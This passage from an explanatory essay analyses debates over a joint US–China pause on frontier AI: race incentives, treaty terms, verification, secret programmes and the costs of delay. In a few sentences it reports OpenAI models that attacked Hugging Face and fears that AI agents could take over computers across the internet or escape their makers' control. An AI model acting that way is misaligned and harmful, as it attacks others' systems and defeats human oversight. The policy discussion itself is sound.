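The treaty also differs from Plan A in limiting training compute rather than capability. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Under Plan A, the two governments would have to make that prediction, or something close to it, every time they raised the ceiling. A limit on FLOP is cruder, but inspectors can apply it before training starts.

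### Why Alexander does not want to go slower

A longer pause would give alignment researchers more time, but Alexander gives four reasons not to plan on much more than ten years. The most important is that the agreement would probably fall apart. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted a few decades, until the last expired in 2026, and by his count the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He expects that if the United States and China spent fifty years doing nothing in particular, they would end up racing again. These precedents are a good argument against planning for fifty years, but they are less helpful in choosing between ten years and twenty. The short life of the Iran deal is also discouraging for Plan A.

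Alexander's next concern is cheating. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that if China hid the other 1.5% and used them to train the most dangerous military AI it could, China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A longer pause would give China that time. The draft treaty might slow this secret work, because it bans the research that cheaters would otherwise copy, whereas Plan A makes companies publish their research.

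Alexander also expects chips and training methods to keep improving, until a university laboratory could build what now takes a data centre the size of a city. By then, no agreement between governments that distrust each other could work, because anyone might be hiding a few powerful computers. Scher and colleagues conclude from the same trend that governments must ban the research behind it. Alexander thinks stopping this progress completely could require measures that look authoritarian, or a slowdown of the whole economy, and would rather achieve the pause's aims before the technology gets that far.

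His last reason is that the world faces other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which advanced AI might help to prevent. As alignment research progresses, the danger from AI falls while the other dangers accumulate, and at some point further delay adds more danger than it removes. He guesses that this point would come after decades rather than centuries, and perhaps a little later than his other reasons would suggest.

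All four are reasons to use the time well, but they favour Plan A only if AIs at the level of top experts would help with alignment. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts they would. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but expected humans and AIs working together on alignment to converge on wrong answers. He thought the honest answer would probably be to back off, and that people probably wouldn't listen. He hoped Plan A might produce evidence alarming enough to make governments switch to Plan S.

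A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested another answer to the problem of collapsing treaties. The two countries could destroy many of their chips, along with the factories and machines that make them, so that restarting the race would take ten or twenty years. One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. But he worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips could then be decisive, though it would make little difference in a world full of data centres.

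## The argument that China would race ahead

Opponents of a pause often object that China would race ahead, even though every plan for a joint pause includes China. There is a serious argument behind this objection, and Alexander accepts most of its premises, though the Opponent in his essay makes the objection sound like a failure to listen.

### Why the lead might matter

With most inventions, it hardly matters which country comes first. A country that gets cars or electric light a few years late ends up with much the same cars and lamps. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander allowed that superintelligence might be an exception. If an AI could repeatedly improve its own intelligence, the world might get several thousand years of progress in a few years, and a country that started six months ahead could end up with weapons its rivals could not counter. Alexander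 was sceptical of this when he wrote the post, because he thought a shortage of computing power would slow the process.

Even without a sudden leap, a state could use advanced AI in nearly everything it does, from designing weapons to running factories. According to a summary by Fudan University, Dario Amodei argued in a June 2026 policy essay that AI would probably become the dominant resource behind national power. He also worried about governments using it for mass surveillance. A dictator with such surveillance, and with machines to do the work of soldiers and police, would need very little cooperation from the population. Such a regime might be impossible to overthrow, and it could impose its terms on other countries.

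Anthropic's paper on how the competition between America and China might look in 2028 concluded that democracies have to lead in AI, partly because the leaders can shape the rules that govern it. The paper also argued that America and its allies start from a strong position and mostly need to avoid squandering it. A pause looks like an obvious way to squander it. If the lead matters this much and might never be regained, a democracy should not pause unless it fears something even worse than a permanent dictatorship.

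### Four possible outcomes

Suppose America and China can each race or pause. The table ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with America's ranking first in each pair and China's second.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America pauses | Both get time to work on alignment (3, 3) | China takes the lead (1, 4) |
| America races | America extends its lead (4, 1) | The race goes on and both cut corners on safety (2, 2) |

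Whatever China does, America is better off racing. It gets 4 rather than 3 if China pauses, and 2 rather than 1 if China races. The same is true for China. So both countries race and each ends up with 2, although each would have gotten 3 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The Opponent is therefore right that America shouldn't pause alone. But on these rankings, America prefers a joint pause to a race. An agreement that both countries could check and enforce would rule out the two outcomes in which only one of them stops, leaving only the joint pause and the race.

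People who expect a superintelligence to escape its makers' control would rank the joint pause first, above an American lead. If both governments thought this way, neither would be tempted to break the agreement as long as it trusted the other to keep it.

Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe and expects America to win might instead prefer the race to a joint pause, even if China would keep the agreement perfectly. Their reason would be that AI is worth having soon or that America's lead is worth keeping, not that China would race while America stood still.

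The table also treats a lone pause as permanent. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defended a conditional pause, in which a company resumes training if nobody else pauses. The worst outcome would then last only as long as the company was willing to wait.

### From a lone pause to a joint one

An opponent of a joint pause therefore needs to add a claim to the race argument, most simply that China would refuse. But if China refused, America could keep developing AI, and the negotiations would have taken little more than diplomats' time.

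A reader of Astral Codex Ten explained why this might not reassure an opponent. After a refusal, America would have to decide whether to pause anyway, and the reader suspected that many supporters of a joint pause would want it to. Someone who warns that "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" seems unlikely to tell America to resume. On this view, people who call the proposal unilateral are predicting what its supporters will ask for next. By the autumn of 2026, some people were openly asking companies and countries to stop regardless of what others did. The suspicion was reasonable, but it isn't an objection to offering a joint pause.

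China might also sign and then cheat, leaving America to pause alone without knowing it. How much this matters depends on how bad the race is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause both countries keep is worth 80 to America, the race is worth 40, and pausing while China secretly races is worth nothing. If *p* is the chance that China cheats and gets away with it, the agreement is worth 80 × (1 − *p*), which is better than racing as long as *p* is below 50%. For someone who thinks the race is less dangerous and values it at 70, *p* has to be below 12.5%. So two people who agree on how likely China is to cheat can still disagree about signing.

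Finally, China might keep the agreement and gain more from it than America. Another of Alexander's readers pointed out that China is behind in chips, chip factories and the technology inside those factories. If a pause stopped only the training of models, China could spend the time catching up in all three. If the agreement then broke down, America would have lost its lead even though no one had cheated. A reader who disagreed thought America might stay ahead, because its companies would find more uses for existing AI and keep buying chips. Another replied that China's weakness in chips is a reason to negotiate early, since China will have less incentive to agree once it has caught up.

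This argument is the most interesting of the three additions because no amount of inspecting training runs would answer it. Its strength depends on how long the pause lasts. According to Alexander, China expects to need about ten years to catch up with American chip production. A one-year pause would leave most of the American advantage in place. Plan A's agreement would last about as long as China needs to catch up, but its joint control of new chips would prevent China from building up its own stock.

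### Alexander on safety rules and the chip lead

On 26 November 2025, four months before the dialogue, Alexander answered a milder form of the race argument, the claim by opponents of AI safety laws that regulation would make America lose to China. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he assumed there was a race and agreed that the more powerful one expects AI to be, the more it matters that the free world gets it first. He then tried to estimate how much the laws would cost.

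Alexander estimated that America had ten times as much computing power as China, which he thought gave it a lead of one to two years. The bills under discussion in 2025 mostly required large companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help with mass-casualty attacks. He estimated that the tests would cost $25 million. Training GPT-6 would probably cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1% instead. He allowed another 1% for the next round of laws. With 2% added to its costs, a company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best would train one 9.8 times as large.

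*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a post on the blog Strange Loop Canon, argues that safety work can't be separated so cleanly from a company's other work, and that coordinating with evaluators slows the whole cycle of trying and improving ideas. According to the blog, Alexander answered that he had already included this when he raised his estimate from 0.1% to 1%. That is a fair answer, although the 1% was still a guess by a few people he had asked.

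Even if that estimate was ten times too low, he argued, export controls on chips matter far more. He cited projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued as usual. Direct sales of advanced chips to China could cut that to about twice as much. Chhabra (2025) similarly told the Senate on Anthropic's behalf that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

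David Sacks had opposed safety regulation and also worked to loosen the controls on chips. Alexander thought people who worried about losing to China should have had the opposite priorities. Sacks's side argued that selling chips to China would discourage it from making its own. Alexander found this naive because China had taken foreign technology before and still built its own version.

He also thought safety laws might help America in the race. Laws that make companies protect their models from theft by an escaped AI also protect the models from Chinese spies, and location tags on chips would make the chips harder to smuggle. Governments could use the same tags to monitor a future pause.

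A company that adds 1% to its training costs keeps nearly all its lead, but a country that stops while its rival continues still loses a month of its lead every month. If America is one to two years ahead, as Alexander estimates, it could stop alone for at most that long before China caught up. Under Scher and colleagues' estimate, the limit would be six months.

### What opponents were answering

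Alexander guessed that about 80% of articles against a pause treat it as unilateral. Nine statements by prominent people show how much the objections vary.

The investor Bill Ackman and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, both made this argument soon after the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023. Ackman tweeted that a six-month halt would give "the bad guys" six more months to catch up. Schmidt told the *Australian Financial Review* in April that he opposed the halt because it would "simply benefit China". Like the Opponent, both men replied as if China would carry on, although the letter had asked for a verifiable pause that would "include all key actors". In their defence, the letter did not mention China or explain how anyone would get Chinese companies to join.

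Some objections don't depend on any view about China. That April, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng argued in an online discussion that human-level AI was still far away and that stopping research would hold back useful applications. Sacks also doubted the danger in August 2025, when he wrote on X that forecasts of one AI rapidly improving itself and leaving all the others behind had turned out wrong.

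Marc Andreessen's argument is closer to the Opponent's. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he called Chinese dominance in AI the greatest risk and proposed Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose." He was arguing against a wide range of proposed restrictions and did not discuss a joint pause as an alternative to winning.

Vice President J. D. Vance had a better reason to bring up China, because he had been asked about an American pause. In May 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and wondered what would happen if China didn't pause too. People who raise China against the Sanders bill have the same reason, since Congress can stop construction only in America.

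| Statement | What it answered | Was a joint pause considered? |
|---|---|---|
| Ackman, March 2023 | The open letter's six-month pause | No |
| Schmidt, April 2023 | The open letter's six-month pause | No |
| LeCun and Ng, April 2023 | The open letter's six-month pause | Not relevant to their main objection |
| Andreessen, June 2023 | Calls to restrict or ban AI development | No |
| Nora Belrose, September 2023 | A pause in general | Yes, but she thought a realistic pause would not be international |
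| Vance, May 2025 | A question about an American pause | Only by asking whether China would pause too |
| The White House's AI Action Plan, with an introduction signed by Sacks and two others, July 2025 | Regulation that might slow American companies | No |
| Sacks, August 2025 | Forecasts of rapid self-improvement | Not relevant to his objection |
| Amodei, December 2026 | A pause on AI development | Yes, but he thought China very unlikely to join |

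Only Ackman and Schmidt clearly treat a proposal meant for everybody as if it applied to one side, though Andreessen comes fairly close. This sample can't confirm or refute Alexander's figure of 80%. It consists of famous people rather than a random selection, and several of them were not discussing a pause at all. Alexander was also talking about articles, which most of these statements are not. Testing his figure would require collecting every article against a pause from a fixed set of publications and agreeing beforehand on what counts as ignoring the joint version.

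The sample does show that the charge is unfair to some opponents, such as Belrose.

### Amodei's slowdown

Amodei is harder to classify, because he accepts much of the case for a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down. He published it in September 2026, a few days after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Amodei wrote that AI had advanced much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI models that had attacked Hugging Face, and feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of AI agents might be able to take over computers across the internet.

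In 2023, he thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Studying them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen in strict order. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments where competition law made this difficult. Democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He said "pacing" did not mean halting training.

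Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all agreed in public within a day. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had spoken against slowing down. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed President Trump's resistance, the profit motive, and competition at home and abroad among the obstacles. The companies could in theory have slowed down at any time, but their proposals depended on everyone slowing down together.

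Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial competition was dangerous but did not want the industry to police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was currently winning. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. The headline resembles something the Opponent might say, but it is an odd description of the plan, because Amodei had asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to stop Chinese companies using data centres abroad.

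Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the Chinese commerce ministry had attacked the plan. Amodei's chip controls would help America keep its lead while it slowed down, but they also make it harder to ask China for cooperation. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) wanted to persuade China more directly, and argued in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that the Chinese had to become properly scared of AI too.

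In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, and a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and it is possible to build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

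Only the first reason depends on somebody else continuing. If China paused too, it would not build powerful AI first, at least while the agreement held. The other two are reasons to want AI soon, so they would apply even to a joint pause. Amodei's sentence therefore mixes an objection to pausing alone with objections to pausing at all, which is a subtler version of the confusion Alexander made fun of.

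A week later, on 6 December, Amodei wrote on X that American companies should not pause unless China did, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He called the chances of China joining a global pause "very low" but added, "but we should try". EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reported that he also doubted such an agreement could last. He thought it more realistic that the democracies would slow down and restrict China's access to technology, while China held back its own AI because the Communist Party saw it as a threat to itself.

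This is much closer to the Supporter's view than to the Opponent's, and it is also close to his company's earlier position. CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reported Anthropic's statement in June that a real pause would need major companies in America and China to stop at the same time, under rules that everyone could verify. Amodei still expects the attempt to fail, but he no longer calls a joint pause undesirable.

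### Whether America's lead is long enough

Amodei's plan relies mostly on a slowdown at home. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that America was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and had other ways to hold China back. But he thought Anthropic's idea of good safety practice was still woefully inadequate, so a race between companies to match it would not achieve much.

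Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project objected that America's lead over China was far too short for what Amodei wanted to do with it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, read Amodei as implying that America could make the risk very small without much help from other countries. Lifland thought this would take many years of slowdown, because nobody was within a year or two of knowing how to align a superintelligence with high confidence. He thought America would therefore probably need an international agreement, and he wanted it to pause first while it tried to negotiate one.

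Lifland also estimated how much time Amodei's measures would gain. Amodei had suggested an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days. If it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's experiment, a 14-day wait, would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if companies kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. Anthropic was also postponing one large training run by six weeks while its research continued, which Lifland estimated would cause a delay of two or three days. He warned that the estimates were very uncertain and thought the last one was slightly too low.

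If the estimates are even roughly right, the waiting periods would not gain the year or two that Amodei hoped for. America would keep most of its lead, but mainly because the waiting periods would barely slow it down. If China really is only about six months behind, a domestic slowdown long enough to gain a year or two could erase that lead, unless export controls slowed China by a similar amount. Amodei is counting on such controls. Lifland would use them too if negotiations failed, but he does not expect them to provide the many years he thinks alignment needs.

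## Objections to the terms of a joint pause

Some critics understood that the proposal was for a joint pause and asked how it would work. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped write the White House's AI Action Plan, posed five questions to people who want to pause or stop AI. The economist Tyler Cowen shared them in Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?*.

Ball supposed that the United States and China had agreed to pause. He asked what test they would have to pass before the pause ended, who would judge the result, and what would happen if they disagreed about it. He asked whether America would need capital controls (limits on moving money abroad) to stop its investors from funding chip factories, data centres or AI laboratories in other countries. He also asked whether it would have to revoke the passports of AI researchers and chip engineers to keep them from leaving to work elsewhere,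 and what supporters thought of the fact that autocracies commonly use both measures. Finally, he asked whether every country able to host large data centres would have to sign.

Ball may have been replying to Alexander's dialogue, but there is no good evidence that he was. Cowen posted the list on 28 March, according to Society Speaks' *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026), three days after Alexander published the dialogue. Ball's phrase "bilateral US/China agreement" also resembles the Supporter's wording. But Ball addressed supporters of a pause in general, and neither he nor Cowen mentioned Alexander. The San Francisco march and the Sanders bill were recent news too, so the timing proves little.

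In *AI 161 Part 2 Every Debate on AI*, Mowshowitz described another essay that Ball had just published. In it, Ball agreed that building minds smarter than humans was risky but expected people to be able to correct their mistakes along the way. Mowshowitz thought Alexander's Opponent was mostly true to life. He also thought some objections to a pause were good, and he did not want a pause yet.

### What would end the pause

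Alexander had already partly answered Ball's question about the test with the Supporter's green lines. But the Supporter says only that the two governments and the scientists would have "input", and doesn't say who would make the decision.

The detailed proposals are clearer about this. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the council acts only by consensus, so if one country thought AI was safe enough and the other didn't, the restrictions would stay. Plan A is similar, because the two countries raise the ceiling on capability together. But each government could then veto the other's progress for reasons unrelated to safety. A country that was behind might keep finding the evidence inadequate until it had caught up.

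Nobody has a good answer for what the test would be. Lifland wants to prevent existentially dangerous AI until developers know "with high confidence" how to build it safely, but he doesn't say what measurement would establish that confidence.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself, pointed out that America and China have no neutral body above them to judge whether a new model is safe. He made this point in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), six days before the dialogue appeared. Within one country, a company could submit a safety case, a detailed argument that its next model would be safe, to a regulator that does not build AI and can keep the company's secrets. But if Chinese officials helped to judge an American safety case, Washington would assume that the methods described in it would reach Beijing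 immediately. Any secret Chinese project could then use them, which would shorten the time that a pause could safely last.

The two countries could avoid this by giving up secrecy, and Plan A would make companies publish their methods. Carlsmith expects the leading country to resist, because it would lose its advantage in methods even if the agreement later collapsed. He mentions AI-assisted evaluation and more neutral outside judges as possible alternatives, but does not explain how either would work.

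He would also rather have developers meet a safety standard before each new step than pass a single test, with the standard adjusted as circumstances change, for instance if unapproved projects were catching up. He warns against demanding a formal proof of safety or near-universal agreement among experts, since waiting also has dangers. His approach seems more realistic than a single test, but it would make Ball's problem harder, because two rivals would have to agree repeatedly on something that neither knows how to measure.

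So supporters can tell Ball what would happen in a dispute, but not what would count as passing. This is a serious gap, but people who want to continue training have it too, since a company has no agreed measure of whether its next model is safe enough and can currently go ahead without one.

### Keeping money and researchers at home

Ball's question about capital controls is easier to answer. The main proposals restrict chips, and an investor could do little without them. Carlsmith notes that the supply of advanced chips depends heavily on a few companies, such as ASML, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and TSMC, which makes the chips. An American could send a billion dollars to a country outside the agreement, but if the two governments controlled where new chips went, the money would not buy a large AI data centre. Building a separate supply chain would take many years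 and be hard to hide.

General controls on capital therefore look unnecessary. Governments might still want a narrower rule like America's, which since January 2025 has barred American investors from some Chinese ventures in advanced chips and AI.

Researchers are a harder case, because they take their knowledge with them. Carlsmith points out that governments already ban some research, including work on chemical and biological weapons, and he thinks a government making a serious effort can deter most people within its borders. Governments enforce these bans without confining every biologist to the country. The chip industry offers a closer precedent. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to help make certain advanced chips in China, but the rule doesn't stop them from travelling there.

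However, many AI researchers in America are foreign citizens, and the US government would have little control over them once they went home. How much damage they could do there depends on how much computing power they would need. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a post by a supporter of a pause, reproduces a conversation with a critic, antra, who contributes to Anima Labs. Antra thought, without giving figures, that research on more capable AI currently needs fairly little computing power, and that any real threat of regulation would immediately scatter it into grey and black markets. Carlsmith also worries about better methods spreading, but he thinks it helps quite a bit to limit this that researchers currently need a lot of computing power for experiments.

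If he is right, a country would not need to revoke passports for at least the first few years. Revoking them would probably not help much even if antra is right, because people can send ideas abroad without leaving home.

### Autocratic methods and countries that refuse

Democracies already use licensing rules like these, so Ball's two examples are not the strongest evidence for his worry about autocracy. Surveillance is more troubling. Governments would have to watch researchers in rival countries as well as their own to be highly confident that nobody was secretly improving AI methods. Carlsmith calls this surveillance "extremely scary in itself", even with AI tools to protect privacy, and much scarier than inspecting chips.

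This is a strong objection to the draft treaty, which bans research as well as large training runs. It matters less for a pause that restricts only computing power. Carlsmith thinks a large group of countries could sustain such a pause for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer, but he doubts it would last for decades.

Carlsmith also worries about who would end up in charge. A national AI regulator could oversee the technology without building it, just as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any. But between countries, whoever is strong enough to stop everyone else might also become the only one allowed to build AI. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring them to work openly, and giving their powers an expiry date. The draft treaty has no expiry date, so its supporters would have to give up something to reassure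 him. He also points out that unrestrained AI development could concentrate power in one company or government, and he doesn't claim to know which danger is greater.

Supporters mostly answer yes to Ball's question about other countries. PauseAI, Krueger, and Scher and colleagues all want an agreement that covers many more countries than America and China. Ball was willing to leave out Vanuatu. As more countries join, money and researchers have fewer places to go, so there is less need for capital controls or travel bans.

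But some countries would have to be persuaded or forced to join. Carlsmith doubts that North Korea, for example, would do so voluntarily. Refusing it chips would be a mild form of pressure, but attacking its data centres might start a war. A global agreement therefore addresses Ball's questions about money and passports better than his question about autocracy.

### Secret government programmes

Governments might also stop their companies but continue developing AI in secret. One Astral Codex Ten reader thought both sides would want to cheat more than they wanted to stop the other from cheating, so their negotiators might deliberately choose weak inspections. Another reader added that the negotiators might write loopholes into the treaty, so that the public would see an agreement to pause while the two governments had in effect agreed to defect.

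The second reader thought this could be worse than having no agreement. Secret development would be slower, but safety research might almost stop, because outside researchers could study only the last models released before the pause. The secret models would be designed for an arms race, so lessons from the older ones might not apply. The officials in charge would not face public criticism, and the reader cited secret nuclear tests on American soil as an example of what people do without it.

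Someone replied that even this would be a big improvement, because companies would lose the hope of enormous profits that drives the race, and secret projects could not keep improving their models by testing them on the public. The point about profits is persuasive, but safety depends on whether alignment research keeps up with capability, and slowing both might not help.

The objection is strongest against a pause that stops nearly everything. Under Plan A, alignment research would continue on new models up to the shared ceiling. Carlsmith considers this research the main purpose of slowing down. A secret military project could use the published results, but nobody outside the project could ensure that it did.

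How soon such a project became dangerous would depend on its share of the world's chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a project with 10% of the leader's computing power would take a little over two years to match a leader who had stopped, and one with 1% would take about four and a half. Methods would probably improve more slowly during a pause, with fewer people and chips devoted to them, but AI systems that did research could speed up progress again.

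The Biological Weapons Convention, which had no effective means of inspection, is a bad precedent. Carlsmith notes that the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge weapons programme for years. Antra thought the temptation to cheat would be greater with AI, because a government could benefit from a secret AI every day, while a secret weapon of mass destruction is of little use as a threat until others know about it. Antra guessed that somebody would break any ban on training within three or four years.

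Carlsmith doubts that both governments must want to cheat. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your own country races to build superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither races. You have a reason to race if your rival is racing, but if it is holding back, racing would add 40 percentage points to the risk, and winning would probably not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and it is an easier problem than a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave.

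The example works only if both governments believe numbers like these. Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that thinks AI is safe may race whatever its rival does. He also warns that assuming the other side will cheat can be self-fulfilling. A pause would still need inspections, and without good ones it could be as harmful as the reader feared.

### Whether development would start again

Another worry is that AI development might not recover from a pause. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) argued that only two basic forces drive AI progress, Moore's law (the long-running improvement in chips) and the rapid growth of investment. Investors fund AI because they see progress, and their money produces more of it. If a pause broke this cycle, investors might be scared off and slow to return, leaving only the improvement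 in chips. The writer expected an "AI winter", a long period with little funding or interest, and thought that never developing superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction.

Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Scher and colleagues cite, had argued the opposite three weeks earlier. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Grace wrote that if AI development stopped, it was unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. She compared people who worry about this to a man on fire who won't let anyone put him out in case he can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters think, she reasoned, people are unlikely to forget about it. She also thought it strange to take a huge risk now to keep future people from making the decision themselves.

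Grace is more convincing on whether a pause would become permanent. Investors eventually came back after the AI winters of the 1970s and around 1990. The knowledge and many of the chips would survive a pause on frontier training, and companies could still earn money from existing models. Wolajacy may well be right that restarting would be difficult, but difficulty would only delay a restart, and the argument holds only if restarting would be close to impossible.

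Critics in the 2023 debate feared the opposite, a compute overhang and a sudden jump in capability when the pause ended. A single pause is unlikely to both destroy the industry and leave an enormous stock of new chips. Plan A lets the number of chips keep growing, so it carries a much greater risk of a sudden jump, while a treaty that restricted chips and research for decades would be more likely to produce an AI winter.

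Politics might also keep a pause in place after it had stopped being useful. Antra thought that politicians would find it virtually impossible to lift one, and Grace's argument about how much people want AI does not fully resolve this concern. People also wanted cheap electricity, yet many countries made nuclear power plants very hard to build. But countries that wanted nuclear power kept building plants, and a government that badly wanted AI could leave the agreement.

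Carlsmith thinks a decision never to build superintelligence would be a serious mistake. He also thinks it isn't a real option, because any attempt to restrain AI will be too imperfect to last forever. Alexander similarly expects agreements between rivals to fall apart. If they are right, a joint pause is more likely to end too early than too late.

### The cost of waiting

Even a pause that ended on time would delay whatever good a safe superintelligence could do, such as curing diseases. In *Stop!* (2026), Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, offers supporters a partial reply. He writes that companies could still develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and that people have only begun to use the AI they already have. Carlsmith agrees that narrower systems could provide many of these benefits,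 but suspects that they would fall further short of superintelligence than their advocates hope.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the objection more precise in a 2026 analysis, which Carlsmith discusses at length. If a safe superintelligence could greatly extend people's lives, every year of delay means that some people die who might have benefited. But delay also saves lives if alignment research makes superintelligence less likely to kill everyone. The value of delay therefore depends on how fast the risk falls, not on how high it was to begin with. Considering only people alive today, Bostrom concluded that a pause of a few years at most was usually worthwhile, even if the initial risk was as high as 99%.

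Carlsmith's figures favour waiting more than Bostrom's do. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If a year of delay lowers the chance of AI killing everyone by one percentage point, it saves 80 million lives on average, which outweighs the 60 million deaths. Bostrom puts the yearly risk of death at 2.5%, because he assumes people have an average of 40 years left to live. At that rate, 200 million people would die during a year's delay, and the delay would have to lower the risk of AI killing everyone by 2.5 points to save as many.

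Carlsmith thinks an annual death rate of 2.5% is too high. He seems to be right for a short pause, because 0.75% of people die each year. Over several decades, the people alive today would grow old and die at a higher rate, so his figure of 0.75% would become too low.

He also gives a lot of weight to future generations, who would lose everything if humanity died out but little from a few years' delay. For them, the main risk of waiting is that some other disaster might destroy civilisation first, which also worries Alexander. He puts this risk at about 0.1% a year, so a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the danger from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. He thinks researchers could easily manage that for several years, though maybe not for decades.

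These figures also weaken some supporters' case for a pause. Carlsmith criticises people who would pause even if the danger from AI were only 1%, without asking how quickly research was reducing it. Even removing a 1% danger completely would gain only one percentage point, which could justify a delay of at most about sixteen months for people alive today, or about ten years counting future generations.

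How fast the risk falls depends on what people do with the time. Yudkowsky and Soares would use a pause to make some humans more intelligent, so that they could solve alignment. Carlsmith expects most forms of this to take more than a decade, and would rather have AI systems do most of the alignment research. The AI available during a pause also affects how much harm the delay does. If it cured diseases and helped to prevent pandemics, which is what Plan A aims for, a ten-year delay would do much less harm than Bostrom's figures imply. If it made biological weapons easier to build, the delay would become more dangerous each year.

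All these calculations assume that the pause works and that governments end it at the right time. Carlsmith does not expect a real pause to go this smoothly, and he says it could do more harm than good even while AI still poses a significant danger. He still thinks governments should prepare the means to slow down, which he calls "building the brakes", in case stronger evidence of danger appears. In his view, critics who accept that humanity might need more time to survive, but oppose any serious slowdown, are planning to die if humanity does need that time.

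## Calls to stop without waiting for China

In the March dialogue, the Supporter says that "almost nobody" wants a unilateral pause. In October, Alexander (2026) argued at length in *Against SURA* against people who did want one, and by then he thought they were winning the argument in his own community. Both claims can be true only if many people changed their minds in between.

### What campaigners wanted in March

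Most of the well-known appeals asked everybody to stop, but several allowed for one country or company stopping first. The open letter of March 2023 mainly asked all AI labs for a joint pause that included every key actor. It added that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. It did not say whether a government should wait for others, so an American official could have followed that advice by imposing a moratorium alone.

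The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. It doesn't specify who would impose the ban or whether they should wait for China. Either a treaty or an act of Congress would fit the wording. The statement is only one sentence long, and its vagueness probably made it easier to sign.

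PauseAI is a harder case because it apparently wants a joint pause as the goal but would welcome a unilateral one as a first step. The Supporter in the dialogue quotes the group's answer to people who worry about China, which is that it is primarily asking for an international pause. PauseAI's proposal reportedly adds that individual countries can and should act right now, which the Supporter doesn't quote.

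The passage from Yudkowsky's book fairly represents his position, since the book argues for a worldwide ban. In a March 2023 article for *Time*, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, but added that "if the policy starts with the U.S.", China would need to see that America was trying to prevent a disaster and was not seeking an advantage. He was already treating a pause by America alone as a possible first step, which is close to what others proposed in the autumn of 2026.

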